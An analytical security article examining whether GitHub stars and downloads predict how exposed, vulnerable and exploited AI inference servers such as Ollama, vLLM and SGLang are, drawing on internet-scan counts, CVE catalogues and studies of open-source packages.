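# Does the popularity of AI inference servers predict which ones are attacked? GitHub stars, install base and CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities list

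## What are AI inference servers, and what could their popularity predict?

An AI inference server is a program that loads a trained model and answers requests to it over a network. Companies, universities and hobbyists run one when they want to use a language model on their own machines instead of renting access from a provider such as OpenAI. vLLM, Ollama, SGLang and LMDeploy are well-known examples. All four are open source, so anyone can run the code or search it for mistakes.

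Security teams rarely have time to fix every flaw in the software they run, so they prioritize. Many start with the most widely used programs, which assumes that attackers prefer popular software. Others wait until the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) adds a flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list, which assumes that the list covers most of what attackers do.

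### What happens to one request

On its first run, vLLM downloads a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and loads them into memory, according to a Red Hat guide. It then offers the model over HTTP, the protocol of the web, in the same request format that OpenAI uses. Software written for OpenAI's service can therefore use a private vLLM server with little change.

Suppose someone types a question into a company's chat page. The page sends an HTTP request to a server address ending in /v1/chat/completions, where, according to the cloud provider Ubicloud, vLLM's API server receives it. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes the next steps. The program splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives the request an ID and puts it in a queue. At every step, a scheduler decides which waiting requests run next. The model first processes the whole prompt in one pass, called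 prefill, and produces the first token of the answer. It then generates the rest in decode passes, usually one token at a time, until it reaches a stop signal or a length limit. To avoid recomputing everything for each token, the server keeps intermediate results in a key-value cache on the graphics processor (GPU). The server then converts the answer's tokens back into text and returns it.

Gordic points out that the core inference engine works only offline. A separate web layer turns it into a server, and that layer is the part that strangers on the internet can reach.

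Other programs usually run alongside inference servers. A gateway such as LiteLLM passes requests to the model provider the operator has chosen; *Flama* (2026), a paper on a Python web framework, calls it a translator because it runs no models itself. Agent builders such as Langflow let people connect a model to tools and data. A notebook such as marimo lets researchers write and run code on a page, and a model tracker such as MLflow keeps records of training runs and stored models. "AI serving tools" refers to the whole group, including inference servers. The boundaries between these categories are loose. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) classifies vLLM as an inference engine and Ollama as a serving framework, though both load a model and answer requests to it.

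### What an attacker finds there

The GPU is the obvious target for intruders, who can use it to mine cryptocurrency or run a model at the owner's expense. Hou and colleagues add that intruders can steal or delete the models. Anyone who can reach Ollama's interface can do either, because it requires no password by default.

The credentials on these servers are often worth more than the hardware. A LiteLLM gateway can hold keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Azure and Gemini at once, and may also have permissions in the operator's cloud account. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* draws on the cloud-security company's honeypots, which are decoy systems that record attacks. Some intruders on these decoys took LiteLLM's master key from the running program's memory, where a search of the disk would not have found it. In the same sessions, they also asked the gateway which model was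 behind it, which helps an attacker choose between stealing the key and using up the owner's paid quota. Notebooks also tend to hold database connections and cloud keys, because researchers need those to work.

Wiz reports that most AI tools ship without authentication, including marimo, Flowise, Langflow and Ollama. It found self-hosted AI software in 90% of cloud environments but self-hosted models in only 63%, so many organisations run other AI tools without an inference server.

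### From a flaw to an attack

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone do something its owner did not intend. Two kinds matter most for AI serving tools. Remote code execution lets an attacker run commands on the machine over a network. Server-side request forgery (SSRF) lets an attacker make the server fetch addresses that the attacker cannot reach directly, such as an internal address that returns cloud credentials.

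When disclosure goes as intended, a researcher finds a flaw and privately tells the maintainers, the people who look after the project. The maintainers write a fix, release a new version and publish an advisory, often on the code-hosting site GitHub. The advisory is a public notice that describes the flaw and lists the affected versions. Most advisories carry a severity score out of ten, and "critical" means nine or above. The flaw also receives a CVE number, the public identifier that scanners and databases use. Operators then install the new version if they hear about it in time.

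Anyone can see a fix to an open-source program as soon as it enters the code, and Wiz found that attackers often build exploits (working methods of using a flaw) from such fixes before any CVE exists. An advisory can also be published before the flaw has a CVE number. Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026), by the research team of another cloud-security company, notes that an organisation relying on CVE-based scanning would detect nothing during that gap.

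An exploitation attempt occurs when a real attacker tries to use a flaw, whether or not it works. Scanning for machines that might be vulnerable does not count. Once there is evidence of exploitation, CISA may add the flaw to its KEV list, or the company VulnCheck may add it to its own larger list, which includes CISA's entries. Both lists cover past exploitation, while the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives a daily estimate for each CVE of the chance that someone will exploit it in the next 30 days.

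Time to exploit is the time from publication to the first observed attempt, and the figure depends heavily on which publication it is measured from. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, gives a median of 80 days from CVE publication for flaws added to VulnCheck's list in the first half of 2026. For 23% of those flaws, there was evidence of exploitation on or before the day the CVE was published, so their time to exploit by this measure is zero or less.

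### How rare exploitation is

By mid-November 2026, the organizations that assign vulnerability numbers had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities for the year, over twice the total for 2025, according to VulnCheck figures reported in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), dated 9 November, gives a lower running total of 93,450 published CVEs.

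Attackers use very few published vulnerabilities. The commonly cited figure, 1.4%, comes from Garrity, who divided the number of flaws that VulnCheck added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 (495) by the number of CVEs published in those six months. The two groups only partly overlap, because many flaws reach the list months or years after publication. The 1.4% is therefore not the share of this year's 100,000 flaws that attackers have used.

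Figures that follow the same flaws over time are lower. VulnCheck (2026) found that attackers had exploited about 1% of 2025's CVEs by the end of that year. In the first half of 2026, roughly 200 CVEs, or a little over half a percent, reached the list within 31 days of publication. Both shares will rise as late evidence comes in.

There is also a case for not dividing exploited vulnerabilities by published ones at all. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that combines several catalogues, shows 57,883 published CVEs and 674 newly listed exploited ones for the first eight months of 2026, and keeps the two counts separate on purpose. More organisations may now issue CVE numbers, which raises the number published but not the number exploited. That would explain part of the fall in Garrity's ratio from 2.7% in late 2023. Sources also differ widely in what they count as exploited. Greig (2026),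 in *Google*, reported that Google's threat analysts had counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in those eight months. That is about one in 400 of the published CVEs on Zero Day Clock, while Garrity's ratio is about one in 70.

So the base rate of exploitation is around 1% or below. Even if flaws in popular projects were twice as likely to be exploited as the average, more than 97 in 100 of them would still go unused. But the average includes flaws that need a password or physical access to the machine. A flaw that gives a stranger full control of an internet-facing server is much more likely to be attacked than the average CVE. AI products account for 28 of Garrity's 495 entries, but he gives no total for CVEs in AI products, so their exploitation rate is unknown.

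### What popularity measures

Popularity here means public interest in a project, usually measured by GitHub stars. A star is a bookmark that takes one click to add, and the person who adds it may never run the program. Download counts reflect use more closely, but they can be too high because automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly, or too low because a company can download it once and copy it to a thousand machines.

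A security team would like to know the install base, which is the number of copies running. Most copies run inside private networks, where outsiders can't count them. Outsiders can see only exposed servers, which are copies that can be reached from the public internet, whether or not they require a password.

*Understanding Efficient LLM Serving* (Majidi, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) measured popularity and adoption separately for five serving frameworks, including vLLM, SGLang and LMDeploy. It measured adoption by searching public Python code on GitHub for files that import each framework. vLLM ranked first on both measures, which suggests that stars reflect adoption to some extent, at least at the top. But an import in public code doesn't show that a server is running, and a company that starts vLLM from the command line may have no public code that imports it.

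The same study also shows how research can leave out small projects. Its GitHub search for serving frameworks returned 439 repositories, but only 26 remained after it filtered for at least 500 stars, a common step in this kind of research. "Niche" is also a relative term. Sysdig applied it to marimo, which had about 20,000 stars in April 2026, because Langflow had more than 145,000.

### Four things it might predict

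People who say that popular software is riskier may mean any of four things, and each needs its own evidence.

Popular projects may have more exposed servers, since more copies in use should mean more copies left open by accident. But the number of exposed servers also depends on who runs the program and its default settings. A tool for hobbyists that listens on every network connection could leave far more machines open than an equally popular one that professionals keep behind a firewall.

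More popular servers may have more known flaws, since researchers tend to look for flaws in projects they have heard of. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), from APNIC, the body that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, warns that more vulnerabilities need not mean more risk and observes that many open-source projects are only now coming under sustained scrutiny. A project may have few CVEs because its developers are careful or because nobody has examined it.

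A third meaning is more attacks, or faster ones. The two don't always occur together, because a single attacker can make the time to exploit very short, while a high volume takes many attackers or a lot of automation.

The last is appearance on the KEV list, which requires that an attack occurs, someone reports it, and CISA adds the entry.

A project can score high on one of these and low on another. Langflow has many stars and has been attacked, but Garrity describes intruders using two Langflow flaws that were not on CISA's list when he wrote in July 2026. Marimo had far fewer stars and also had no entry on the list when it was first attacked.

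### The two positions

The traditional view is that attackers target widely used software, because building an exploit and finding machines to use it on is more worthwhile when there are more machines. VulnCheck's *2026 State of Exploitation* (2026) supports this for 2025. Attackers still focused on internet-facing and widely deployed technology, though they also opportunistically attacked many less common products, including AI products. Garrity likewise found that attackers were quicker to exploit flaws in security tools, developer tools and device-management platforms than in other categories, and thinks wide deployment is a likely reason, along with the access such products give. In his figures, however, a third of the newly listed flaws were in content management systems, many of them in WordPress plugins. WordPress is very popular, but a given plugin may have few users, so it is unclear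 whether to measure the popularity of WordPress or of the plugin.

Sysdig's researchers took the opposing view in April 2026, after an attacker tried a new marimo flaw on one of their decoys less than ten hours after the advisory appeared. They wrote that any internet-facing application with a critical advisory "is a target, regardless of its ...". They infer that attackers watch advisories for all kinds of software and can turn one into a working exploit within hours. They also acknowledge that mass scanning had historically focused on larger platforms such as Langflow.

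An attack is profitable, roughly, when *N* × *v* is greater than *c*, where *N* is the number of vulnerable machines an attacker can reach, *v* is the average value of breaking into one, and *c* is the cost of building the exploit and finding the machines. If *c* is large, only widely used software is worth attacking, as the traditional view holds. If the advisory gives the vulnerable address and no password is required, *c* falls close to zero, and a few dozen machines holding cloud keys may be enough to make an attack profitable. Popularity would then still affect how many attacks a program draws in total, but it would be little help in predicting whether the program is attacked at all.

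Both views could therefore be right about volume and still lead to opposite advice for someone who runs a little-known inference server and has just read a critical advisory for it. On the traditional view, the fix can probably wait for the next maintenance window, but if Sysdig is right, the operator has to install it that day.

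## Do stars and downloads show how many servers can be reached from the internet?

Researchers count exposed servers with search engines such as FOFA, Shodan and Censys. These connect to addresses across the internet on many ports (the numbered channels on which programs listen) and store the replies. Researchers can then search the replies for a program's fingerprint, which may be its usual port, the title of its web page or a phrase such as "Ollama is running".

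### Fifteen tools in April 2025

Hou and colleagues wrote fingerprints for 15 tools and used them to search FOFA. They tested the searches on known copies, refined them, and checked part of the results by hand. By 20 April 2025 they had found 320,102 services, almost half of them Ollama. Open WebUI, a chat page that people often put in front of Ollama, was second with 37,242. vLLM had only 6,077.

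A service that strangers can reach may still reject their requests. To test this, the team took 158 request addresses from the tools' documentation, for tasks such as generating text or listing models, and sent requests without a password to a sample of each tool's services.

The table covers the tools that run models on the operator's own hardware. Jan and GPT4All are local chat programs, llama.cpp is a lightweight engine written in C and C++, Ray Serve scales models up as demand grows, and Llamafile packs a model and the software that runs it into a single file. The last column is the number of services found multiplied by the share that answered.

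| Tool | Services found | Answered without a password | Implied open services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 155,423 | 309 of 384 | about 125,000 |
| Jan | 28,445 | 5 of 380 | about 370 |
| vLLM | 6,077 | 10 of 362 | about 170 |
| llama.cpp | 4,234 | 36 of 353 | about 430 |
| GPT4All | 2,572 | 13 of 335 | about 100 |
| Ray Serve | 365 | 1 of 188 | about 2 |
| Llamafile | 39 | 29 of 36 | about 31 |

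Ollama outnumbers vLLM 26 to 1 among services found and roughly 740 to 1 among services that answered. Because only ten vLLM services answered, the second ratio could be anywhere from 400 to 1,400 to 1.

The number of exposed copies is also a poor guide to how open they are. Across the 13 tools that the team probed, the rank correlation between the number of services found and the share that answered was about −0.1, where 1 means that the two orderings match, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one reverses the other. Llamafile was as open as Ollama but had a tiny fraction of the copies. The chat pages Open WebUI and NextChat had more than 25,000 services each, which almost never answered.

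### Stars beside the counts

If stars predicted exposure closely, projects would have similar numbers of exposed services per thousand stars. *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026), by LeakIX, which scans the internet for open systems, reports that Ollama had more than 100,000 stars in February 2026. With 100,000 as a round figure, the April 2025 count of exposed Ollama services comes to about 1,550 per thousand stars. At that rate, vLLM's 6,077 exposed services would correspond to about 3,900 stars, Ray Serve's 365 to about 235, and Llamafile's 39 to about 25.

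The last two figures are absurdly low for projects that Hou and colleagues selected partly for their popularity with open-source developers. The counts at the top and bottom of the table differ by a factor of 4,000, much more than the star counts of well-known projects could. Ollama probably had fewer stars in April 2025 than ten months later, but a lower figure would make the implied numbers even smaller.

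This rules out a fixed ratio. Projects with more stars might still tend to have more exposed servers, and Ollama, which is high on both measures, fits that weaker claim. But one project can't establish a trend, and even all seven in the table would make a weak test, because the two rankings would have to match almost perfectly to exclude chance.

Star counts can also be inflated, because sellers offer stars in bulk from fake accounts. Ray Serve shares a repository with the rest of Ray, a general toolkit for distributed computing, so nobody can tell how many of Ray's stars are for serving models. Downloads are no better a guide to exposure. LeakIX reports millions of Ollama downloads, several times the highest published estimate of exposed Ollama servers. Even allowing for repeat downloads by automated systems, most presumably went to machines that could never be reached from the internet.

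### Why Ollama stands open more often than vLLM

Hou and colleagues describe Ollama as public by default, but *Silent Brothers*, a joint study by Censys and SentinelLABS, a security company's research team, reports that Ollama accepts connections only from its own machine until someone changes one setting. The second account fits LeakIX's explanation that people who want to use the model from another computer set Ollama to listen on every network connection, which lets anyone who finds the address use it.

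Users have asked for a built-in password check in Ollama since October 2023. In September 2024 a contributor submitted working code for a basic login, but Ollama's founder turned it down and suggested that operators put a proxy (a separate program that checks each visitor) in front of the server. The maintainers say login arrangements vary too much to build in. LeakIX calls this negligence, which is a strong word, but it has a point about the result, because thousands of people don't install a proxy even though proxies work.

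vLLM users seem to be more careful, or to have colleagues who are. CyberDesserts' *Inside the Scanners Hunting Exposed AI Infrastructure* (2026), an article from a security blog, also found few exposed vLLM servers and suggests that companies usually run them behind proxies. Hou and colleagues likewise saw tighter access on systems meant for production than on those meant for local use. Neither source surveyed the operators, so this remains a plausible guess.

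Even for Ollama, it is hard to tell who the typical operator is. LeakIX says that the servers it found "aren't hobbyist setups on home networks" and points to four big hosting companies, but those companies account for only a third of the servers (4,097 of 12,269). SentinelLABS, with a much larger set, found 56% of hosts on fixed-line telecom networks, a category that includes home broadband. When it grouped the same hosts by type of infrastructure, 32% were with the largest cloud companies and another 32% were on telecom and residential networks. Large numbers of both hobbyists and companies probably leave Ollama open to the internet.

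Some of the difference between the tools' counts comes from how the searches were done. Ollama's reply includes its name, and few other programs use its port, so it is unusually easy to find. Hou and colleagues searched for vLLM by page title on port 8000, but vLLM mostly returns data to other programs and has no real home page with a title. It is also built with FastAPI, a common Python toolkit that the study counted separately on the same port, so some vLLM servers may be among the 4,526 FastAPI services. The study lists port 8080 for GPT4All, but Cisco gives the default as 4891. If the search required both the title and the port, it would have missed copies running with default settings.

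The counts can also be too high. "Jan" is a first name and the abbreviation of a month, so a page title containing it is weak evidence that the program is running. Hou and colleagues also found 6,206 services under a single domain name, nellasushi.es, all on two internet addresses. That is more than their worldwide total for vLLM. They think automated hosting templates explain such clusters, in which ComfyUI (an image-generation tool), Jan and vLLM were common. There could therefore be far fewer machines running Jan or vLLM than services counted.

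### How many Ollama servers are there?

Ollama servers are so easy to find that many people have counted them, with totals ranging from about 1,100 to more than 300,000. After Hou and colleagues, Cisco published a count in September 2025, as did Censys in *Ollama Drama* (2025). SentinelLABS and LeakIX came next, followed by *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (2026), a post on the blog Insecure Stack, in April 2026 and CyberDesserts in May. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) repeats an estimate from the security company Cyera.

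| Source | When | Ollama servers | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | 20 April 2025 | 155,423 | services in FOFA |
| Cisco | September 2025 | 1,139 | Shodan results on the default port |
| Censys | one day in September 2025 | 21,100, or 10,600 without likely decoys | hosts on any port |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days | 175,108 | every host seen at least once |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | 12,269 | servers with no password |
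| *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* | April 2026 | over 25,000 | Shodan results for the product |
| CyberDesserts | 11 May 2026 | 25,000 to 30,000 | Shodan and Censys compared |
| ThaiCERT | 7 May 2026 | over 300,000 | Cyera's estimate |

The length of the scan affects the SentinelLABS figure most. Of its 175,108 hosts, 36% appeared only once. About 23,000 hosts (13%) appeared more than a hundred times and accounted for about 76% of all sightings. This group is close in size to the 21,100 hosts that Censys found in a single day. Home internet addresses also change, so the longer scan may have counted one computer under several addresses. An attacker searching on a particular day would find a number of hosts closer to the Censys figure.

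Many of those targets would be honeypots, which are decoy servers. Censys noticed that more than half of its 21,100 hosts were on one Amazon network, and over 70% of the Amazon hosts offered 49 or more services each. No host at the German provider Hetzner offered more than 26. Ordinary servers rarely run dozens of unrelated programs, but honeypots do, to attract many kinds of attacker. Censys dropped every host with more than 45 services, which halved its total.

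Hou and colleagues don't describe such a filter, and 88,257 of their 320,102 services were on Amazon. They attribute this to Amazon's convenience for developers, which may be partly right, but the Censys result suggests that many of these services were decoys. Their password test would not have identified the decoys, which are designed to answer.

Differences in search terms can look like growth in the number of exposed servers. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* reports a 22-fold increase in seven months, from the 1,139 servers Cisco found to its own 25,000. It describes the two queries as the same, but Cisco searched Shodan for the word "Ollama" on port 11434, while the later search used Shodan's own product label, which covers every port.

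The port restriction explains little of the gap, because CyberDesserts found 79.8% of Ollama servers on port 11434. But Cisco's count of 1,139 must have been far too low, because Censys counted 10,600 likely genuine servers in the same month. It is fairer to compare the 21,100 hosts, including decoys, that Censys found in September 2025 with the 25,000 to 30,000 in May 2026. That would be a rise of roughly 20% to 40% in eight months.

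Many servers in Cisco's sample identified themselves as Uvicorn, a Python web server, and Cisco treated this as a further sign of Ollama. But Ollama's web layer runs on Gin, a toolkit for the Go language, so a Python server answering on Ollama's port is more likely to be a proxy, an unrelated program or a decoy than Ollama itself.

Far fewer servers answer questions than accept connections. Censys sent two harmless questions to the 10,600 servers it found, and about 1,500 answered at least one. Cisco got answers from 214 of the 1,139 it found. Some of the servers that didn't answer may have been slow, and others had no model loaded, though a visitor could load one.

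Any ratio of servers to stars therefore varies widely between scans. Ollama has 100,000 stars, which gives 11 exposed servers per thousand stars on Cisco's count, 123 on LeakIX's and more than 3,000 on Cyera's. Depending on the scan, an analyst could conclude that Ollama is either unusually safe or unusually exposed for its popularity.

### What people left open in 2026

The widest recent count comes from the annual internet report that Censys published in October 2026. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Censys found 267,915 internet addresses with software from 44 AI-related products in July 2026, up 63% from 164,088 nine months earlier. An earlier preview from Censys (2026) gave about 294,000 addresses for 43 products, up from about 183,000. The two totals differ by nearly a tenth but the growth rates are similar, so the growth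 rate is more reliable than the total.

These totals also cast doubt on Cyera's estimate of 300,000 Ollama servers, which exceeds the count for all 44 products combined. The leading product, n8n, had 113,926 hosts. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical* (Hinton, 2026) notes that this was more than twice as many as the runner-up, an AI agent called OpenClaw. The report also covers Ollama, so Ollama must have had fewer hosts than OpenClaw. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) puts OpenClaw at more than 54,000. Cyera may have counted every server seen over a long period, or included decoys.

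n8n and OpenClaw are not inference servers, so a team that watched only its most popular inference servers would have missed the largest groups of exposed AI software in 2026. n8n automates office workflows and now connects AI models to other services. Two-thirds of its exposed servers had no proxy in front of them. In the preview, the number of exposed copies of the agent builder Langflow rose 169% in nine months, compared with 97% for the LiteLLM gateway.

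OpenClaw shows how fast exposure can change. Pogorelec reports that its first version with a control panel came out on 5 January 2026. Six days later, Censys could see two exposed panels, and by 7 April it could see 85,478. By July the number had fallen by over a third.

How the count changed in between is less clear. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) confirmed 63,070 live copies through Censys on 31 March and described a sharp fall since February, which it attributed partly to security warnings. That is hard to reconcile with the 85,478 found a week later, unless the two searches used different fingerprints. Either way, people do take servers offline after a scare, but few of them remove their GitHub stars. Stars accumulate over a project's whole life, so the total would barely change after a fall like this one.

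AI coding assistants may further weaken the link between stars and the number of reachable servers. Hinton relays Censys's view that many organisations don't know these tools are running, because the assistants let developers set up software in an afternoon, often with permissive settings. If an assistant picks and installs the program, the person who asked for it may never see the project's page to star it.

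### Inference servers that the counts leave out

These studies hardly cover less popular inference servers. The 15 tools in Hou and colleagues' study do not include SGLang, LMDeploy or Nvidia's Triton, and Cisco mentions Triton only as a subject for future work. No one appears to have published a count of exposed SGLang or LMDeploy servers.

Many SGLang servers could still be exposed. Much like Ollama, SGLang accepts connections only from its own machine by default, but Antiproof, a write-up of three SGLang flaws, points out that every serving example in the official installation guide sets it to listen on all network interfaces. The project's ready-made Docker configuration also shares the host machine's network directly. Anyone who follows these instructions on a server without a firewall will expose it to the internet.

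Search engines such as Censys and Shodan need a fingerprint for a program before they can label it, and people presumably write fingerprints for well-known tools first. Even with a fingerprint, labelling takes time. CyberDesserts put a decoy with 13 services online for 72 hours in May 2026, and in that time Censys catalogued six of the services and Shodan one.

Attackers can find these servers without the label. Three-quarters of the traffic to that decoy came from seven IP addresses run as a group, which tried 491 URL paths used by AI tools on the open ports they found, regardless of which program normally used each port. One of the paths was /v1/chat/completions, which vLLM, SGLang and LMDeploy all use for requests, so the same scan would find SGLang and LMDeploy servers even if the people running it had never heard of either project. CyberDesserts thinks the group was a commercial or research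 scanner, not a criminal one, but attackers could use the same method because it needs no special access.

Stars therefore matter less to an attacker than to a defender trying to predict attacks. In the profit calculation, *N* is the number of vulnerable machines the attacker can reach. The attacker can find *N* by scanning, but a defender who has only a star count can make only a poor estimate of it.

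## Do popular projects have more known vulnerabilities?

vLLM had 37 published CVEs in June 2026, according to *vllm-project vllm Vulnerabilities*, a page that collects them from public databases. The same site's *ggml-org llama.cpp Vulnerabilities* listed 13 for llama.cpp. llama.cpp was more popular a year earlier, when *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) reported 76,157 stars for it and 40,876 for vLLM. By these figures, vLLM had about five times as many CVEs per star.

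That doesn't mean vLLM's code is five times worse, because a CVE exists only if someone looked for a flaw, found it, reported it and got a number for it. If a program contains *F* flaws and people have found a share *p* of them, the number of known flaws is *F* × *p*. Outsiders can count the known flaws but not the total, so five CVEs could mean ten flaws with half of them found, or a hundred with 95 undiscovered.

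### Who gets examined

Popularity probably raises *p*, because people choose which projects to study by popularity. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* covered only the top five engines by GitHub stars. Bounty hunters also need a sponsor willing to pay for flaws in a given program. The Go programming language's vulnerability database (2025) links one Ollama flaw to a report on the bounty site huntr.

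Projects also differ in how they handle vulnerability reports. vLLM's security policy describes a vulnerability management team and a group of vendors that hear about flaws before the public does. In llama.cpp's *SECURITY.md*, the maintainers describe themselves as volunteers working on a "reasonable-effort basis" and ask for at least 90 days to fix a problem. Maintainers can also change the number of known vulnerabilities without changing the code. llama.cpp's *security* (2026), a policy change merged in January, narrowed what counts as a vulnerability.

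*You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), a study of flaws in cryptographic libraries, warns that a CVE count may reflect a vendor's reporting policy more than a system's security. Some vendors don't register their flaws, and others register only severe ones.

Counts of reported flaws can make careful projects look less secure than careless ones. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (2022) found that packages with more signs of good security practice also had more reported flaws. The packages averaged 72 million downloads, and the study's model did not control for popularity, so it can't separate the effect of good practice from that of having many users.

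### What studies of open-source packages found

*The Popularity Hypothesis in Software Security* (Ruohonen and Ramadan, 2025) is the largest direct test, though it doesn't study AI software. It covers 381,993 packages written in PHP, a language for websites. Only 777 of them, about 0.2%, had ever had a reported vulnerability. Those 777 had more stars and installations on average than the rest, and the paper concludes that the popularity hypothesis holds.

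The effect is weak, though. Six measures of popularity and the number of releases together explained less than 5% of the variation in reported flaws (adjusted R² of 0.045). Installations had a negative coefficient when the model included the other measures, probably because the measures are highly correlated.

Ruohonen and Ramadan also trained classifiers to pick out the packages with known flaws. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on flawed and unflawed packages, where guessing gives 0.5. Using only the number of releases, the best classifier scored 0.793. Adding all six popularity measures separately raised the best score to 0.840, but adding a single score that merged the six gave a best result of only 0.759. Much of the apparent link between popularity and known flaws may therefore come from a long history of releases, which gives flaws more time to enter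 the code and be discovered.

Even 0.840 would be of little use for choosing which packages to worry about. A classifier that correctly identified 84% of the packages with known flaws and 84% of those without would flag about 61,600 of the PHP packages, but only about 650 of those, or 1%, would have a known flaw.

An earlier study of Java packages, by Siavvas and colleagues in 2018, found that popularity was not a reliable indicator of security. Ruohonen and Ramadan see their result as conflicting with this finding, but the two are compatible if popularity has a real effect that is too small to rely on. Both studies covered only reported flaws. Ruohonen and Ramadan doubt that the other 381,216 packages are free of security problems, and suggest that developers may review popular code more often.

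Popular packages don't seem to release fixes much faster either. *Open or Sneaky?* (2021) found that packages with more dependents (other projects that use them) released fixes slightly sooner after finishing them. The correlation between the number of dependents and the delay was −0.10, which would account for about 1% of the variation in delay.

### Counts for six AI projects

The counts below come mostly from public advisory catalogues. The vLLM count comes from GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package*. For LMDeploy, GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Lmdeploy package* and ecosyste.ms' *Security Advisories for lmdeploy in pypi* each list four flaws, but only two appear in both, so there are at least six.

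GitLab lists nine vulnerabilities for SGLang but omits one in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1919* and another in *SGLang — Vulnerabilities & Security Advisories*. It lists ten for Ollama but omits a critical one that the Nixpkgs security tracker includes. LMCache, which stores intermediate results for servers such as vLLM, had one vulnerability in GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Lmcache package* in July 2026 and has had two more, both critical, since then. LMCache's star count comes from the security company Snyk.

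| Project | GitHub stars | Known flaws | Date of count | Described as needing no login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | over 100,000 (February 2026) | at least 11 | mid-2026 | Ollama has no login |
| llama.cpp | 76,157 (2025) | 13 | June 2026 | not given |
| vLLM | 40,876 (2025) | 56 | 23 October 2026 | at least 7 |
| LMCache | 10,766 (August 2026) | 3 | autumn 2026 | 2 |
| SGLang | – | at least 11 | 24 October 2026 | at least 5 |
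| LMDeploy | – | at least 6 | June to September 2026 | none |

Nvidia's Triton has no row because Nvidia announces flaws in bulletins of its own, which would not be comparable with these lists.

Among the three projects with the most stars, those with more stars have fewer known flaws. This holds even with vLLM's lower count from June. LMCache fits the expected pattern, with the fewest stars and the fewest flaws, but four projects with star counts are too few to draw a conclusion.

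The figures in the last column are minimums. Most of vLLM's descriptions don't mention a login, and vLLM requires a key only if the operator has set one. If a server has no key, strangers could therefore exploit many flaws that an ordinary request can trigger.

The severity of the flaws may matter more than their number. Six of the nine SGLang entries at GitLab involve unsafe unpacking of data, which can let an attacker run code on the machine. vLLM's newer entries are mostly less serious. In early December 2026, ecosyste.ms' *Security Advisories for vllm in pypi* listed 69 entries, 48 of them from roughly the previous three months. Judging by their titles, 30 of those 48 describe ways to crash or overload the server. When many people search a project for flaws, it accumulates records of small ones that nobody would have written up for a little-known project.

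Raw totals can also mislead because they may include duplicates and depend on what counts as a vulnerability. Corgea, a company that sells code scanning, displays 100 vulnerabilities for vLLM, but many appear twice, sometimes with different severity scores. One flaw is listed with scores of both 8.1 and 9.8. GitLab has ten entries for Ollama, but one of them is Ollama's deliberate lack of a password check, listed as a critical vulnerability, so the total would be lower if design decisions were excluded.

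### ShadowMQ and copied code

Projects listed separately in a table may contain the same mistake. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* (November 2025) describes one that had spread through several inference engines. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, vLLM and SGLang among those affected.

A large model often runs as several processes that send each other messages, sometimes across several machines. The engines sent these messages through ZeroMQ, a messaging library, and packed them with pickle, a Python format for storing objects. Unpacking a pickle can run code hidden inside it. That is acceptable if every message comes from a trusted process, but these connections did not check who was sending, so anyone who could reach one could take over the server.

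Oligo first found this flaw in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, then found nearly identical code elsewhere. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with the comment "Adapted from vLLM". Modular's Max Server had borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang.

The fixes spread less easily than the code. Meta replaced pickle in October 2024. In May 2025, vLLM made a safer engine the default and Nvidia added a check on message senders to its TensorRT-LLM engine. Modular released a fix in June. SGLang's maintainers acknowledged the problem, but Oligo calls their fixes incomplete. Oligo also found that Microsoft's research engine, Sarathi-Serve, was still vulnerable.

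This makes CVE counts an unreliable measure of safety. Oligo points out that flaws like these can persist without a CVE, so a project that never fixed its copy of the code may have fewer CVEs than the project it copied from. In March 2026, two more flaws of this type, in other parts of SGLang, received CVE numbers. Both let attackers run code without logging in.

Oligo also found thousands of unencrypted ZeroMQ connections reachable from the internet. Many other programs use ZeroMQ, and Oligo attributes only some of the connections to inference servers.

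A shared file format can have a similar effect without any copying, because each program that supports it has to read complicated files that may come from a hostile source. Openwall's *Security Advisory* (2026) notes that llama.cpp, Ollama and the desktop program LM Studio all load models stored in the GGUF format, and it describes several flaws in llama.cpp's code for reading it. Half of the ten Ollama entries at GitLab also involve malicious GGUF files, and vLLM has had a GGUF flaw too.

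### Starlette and LMCache

Starlette is a Python toolkit that directs incoming web requests to the right part of a program. Most people who depend on it probably never chose it, because it comes with FastAPI, which vLLM and many other AI tools use.

The flaw CVE-2026-48710 lets a malformed request get past some access checks in programs built on Starlette. *BadHost*, the write-up that gives the flaw its nickname, lists vLLM, LiteLLM and Text Generation Inference among the affected tools, along with many smaller proxies and control panels. Penligent, a security vendor, reports that the security firm X41 D-Sec found the flaw while auditing vLLM and that CISA added it to the KEV list on 2 September 2026. The audit of one popular project therefore exposed a weakness in many others that nobody was auditing.

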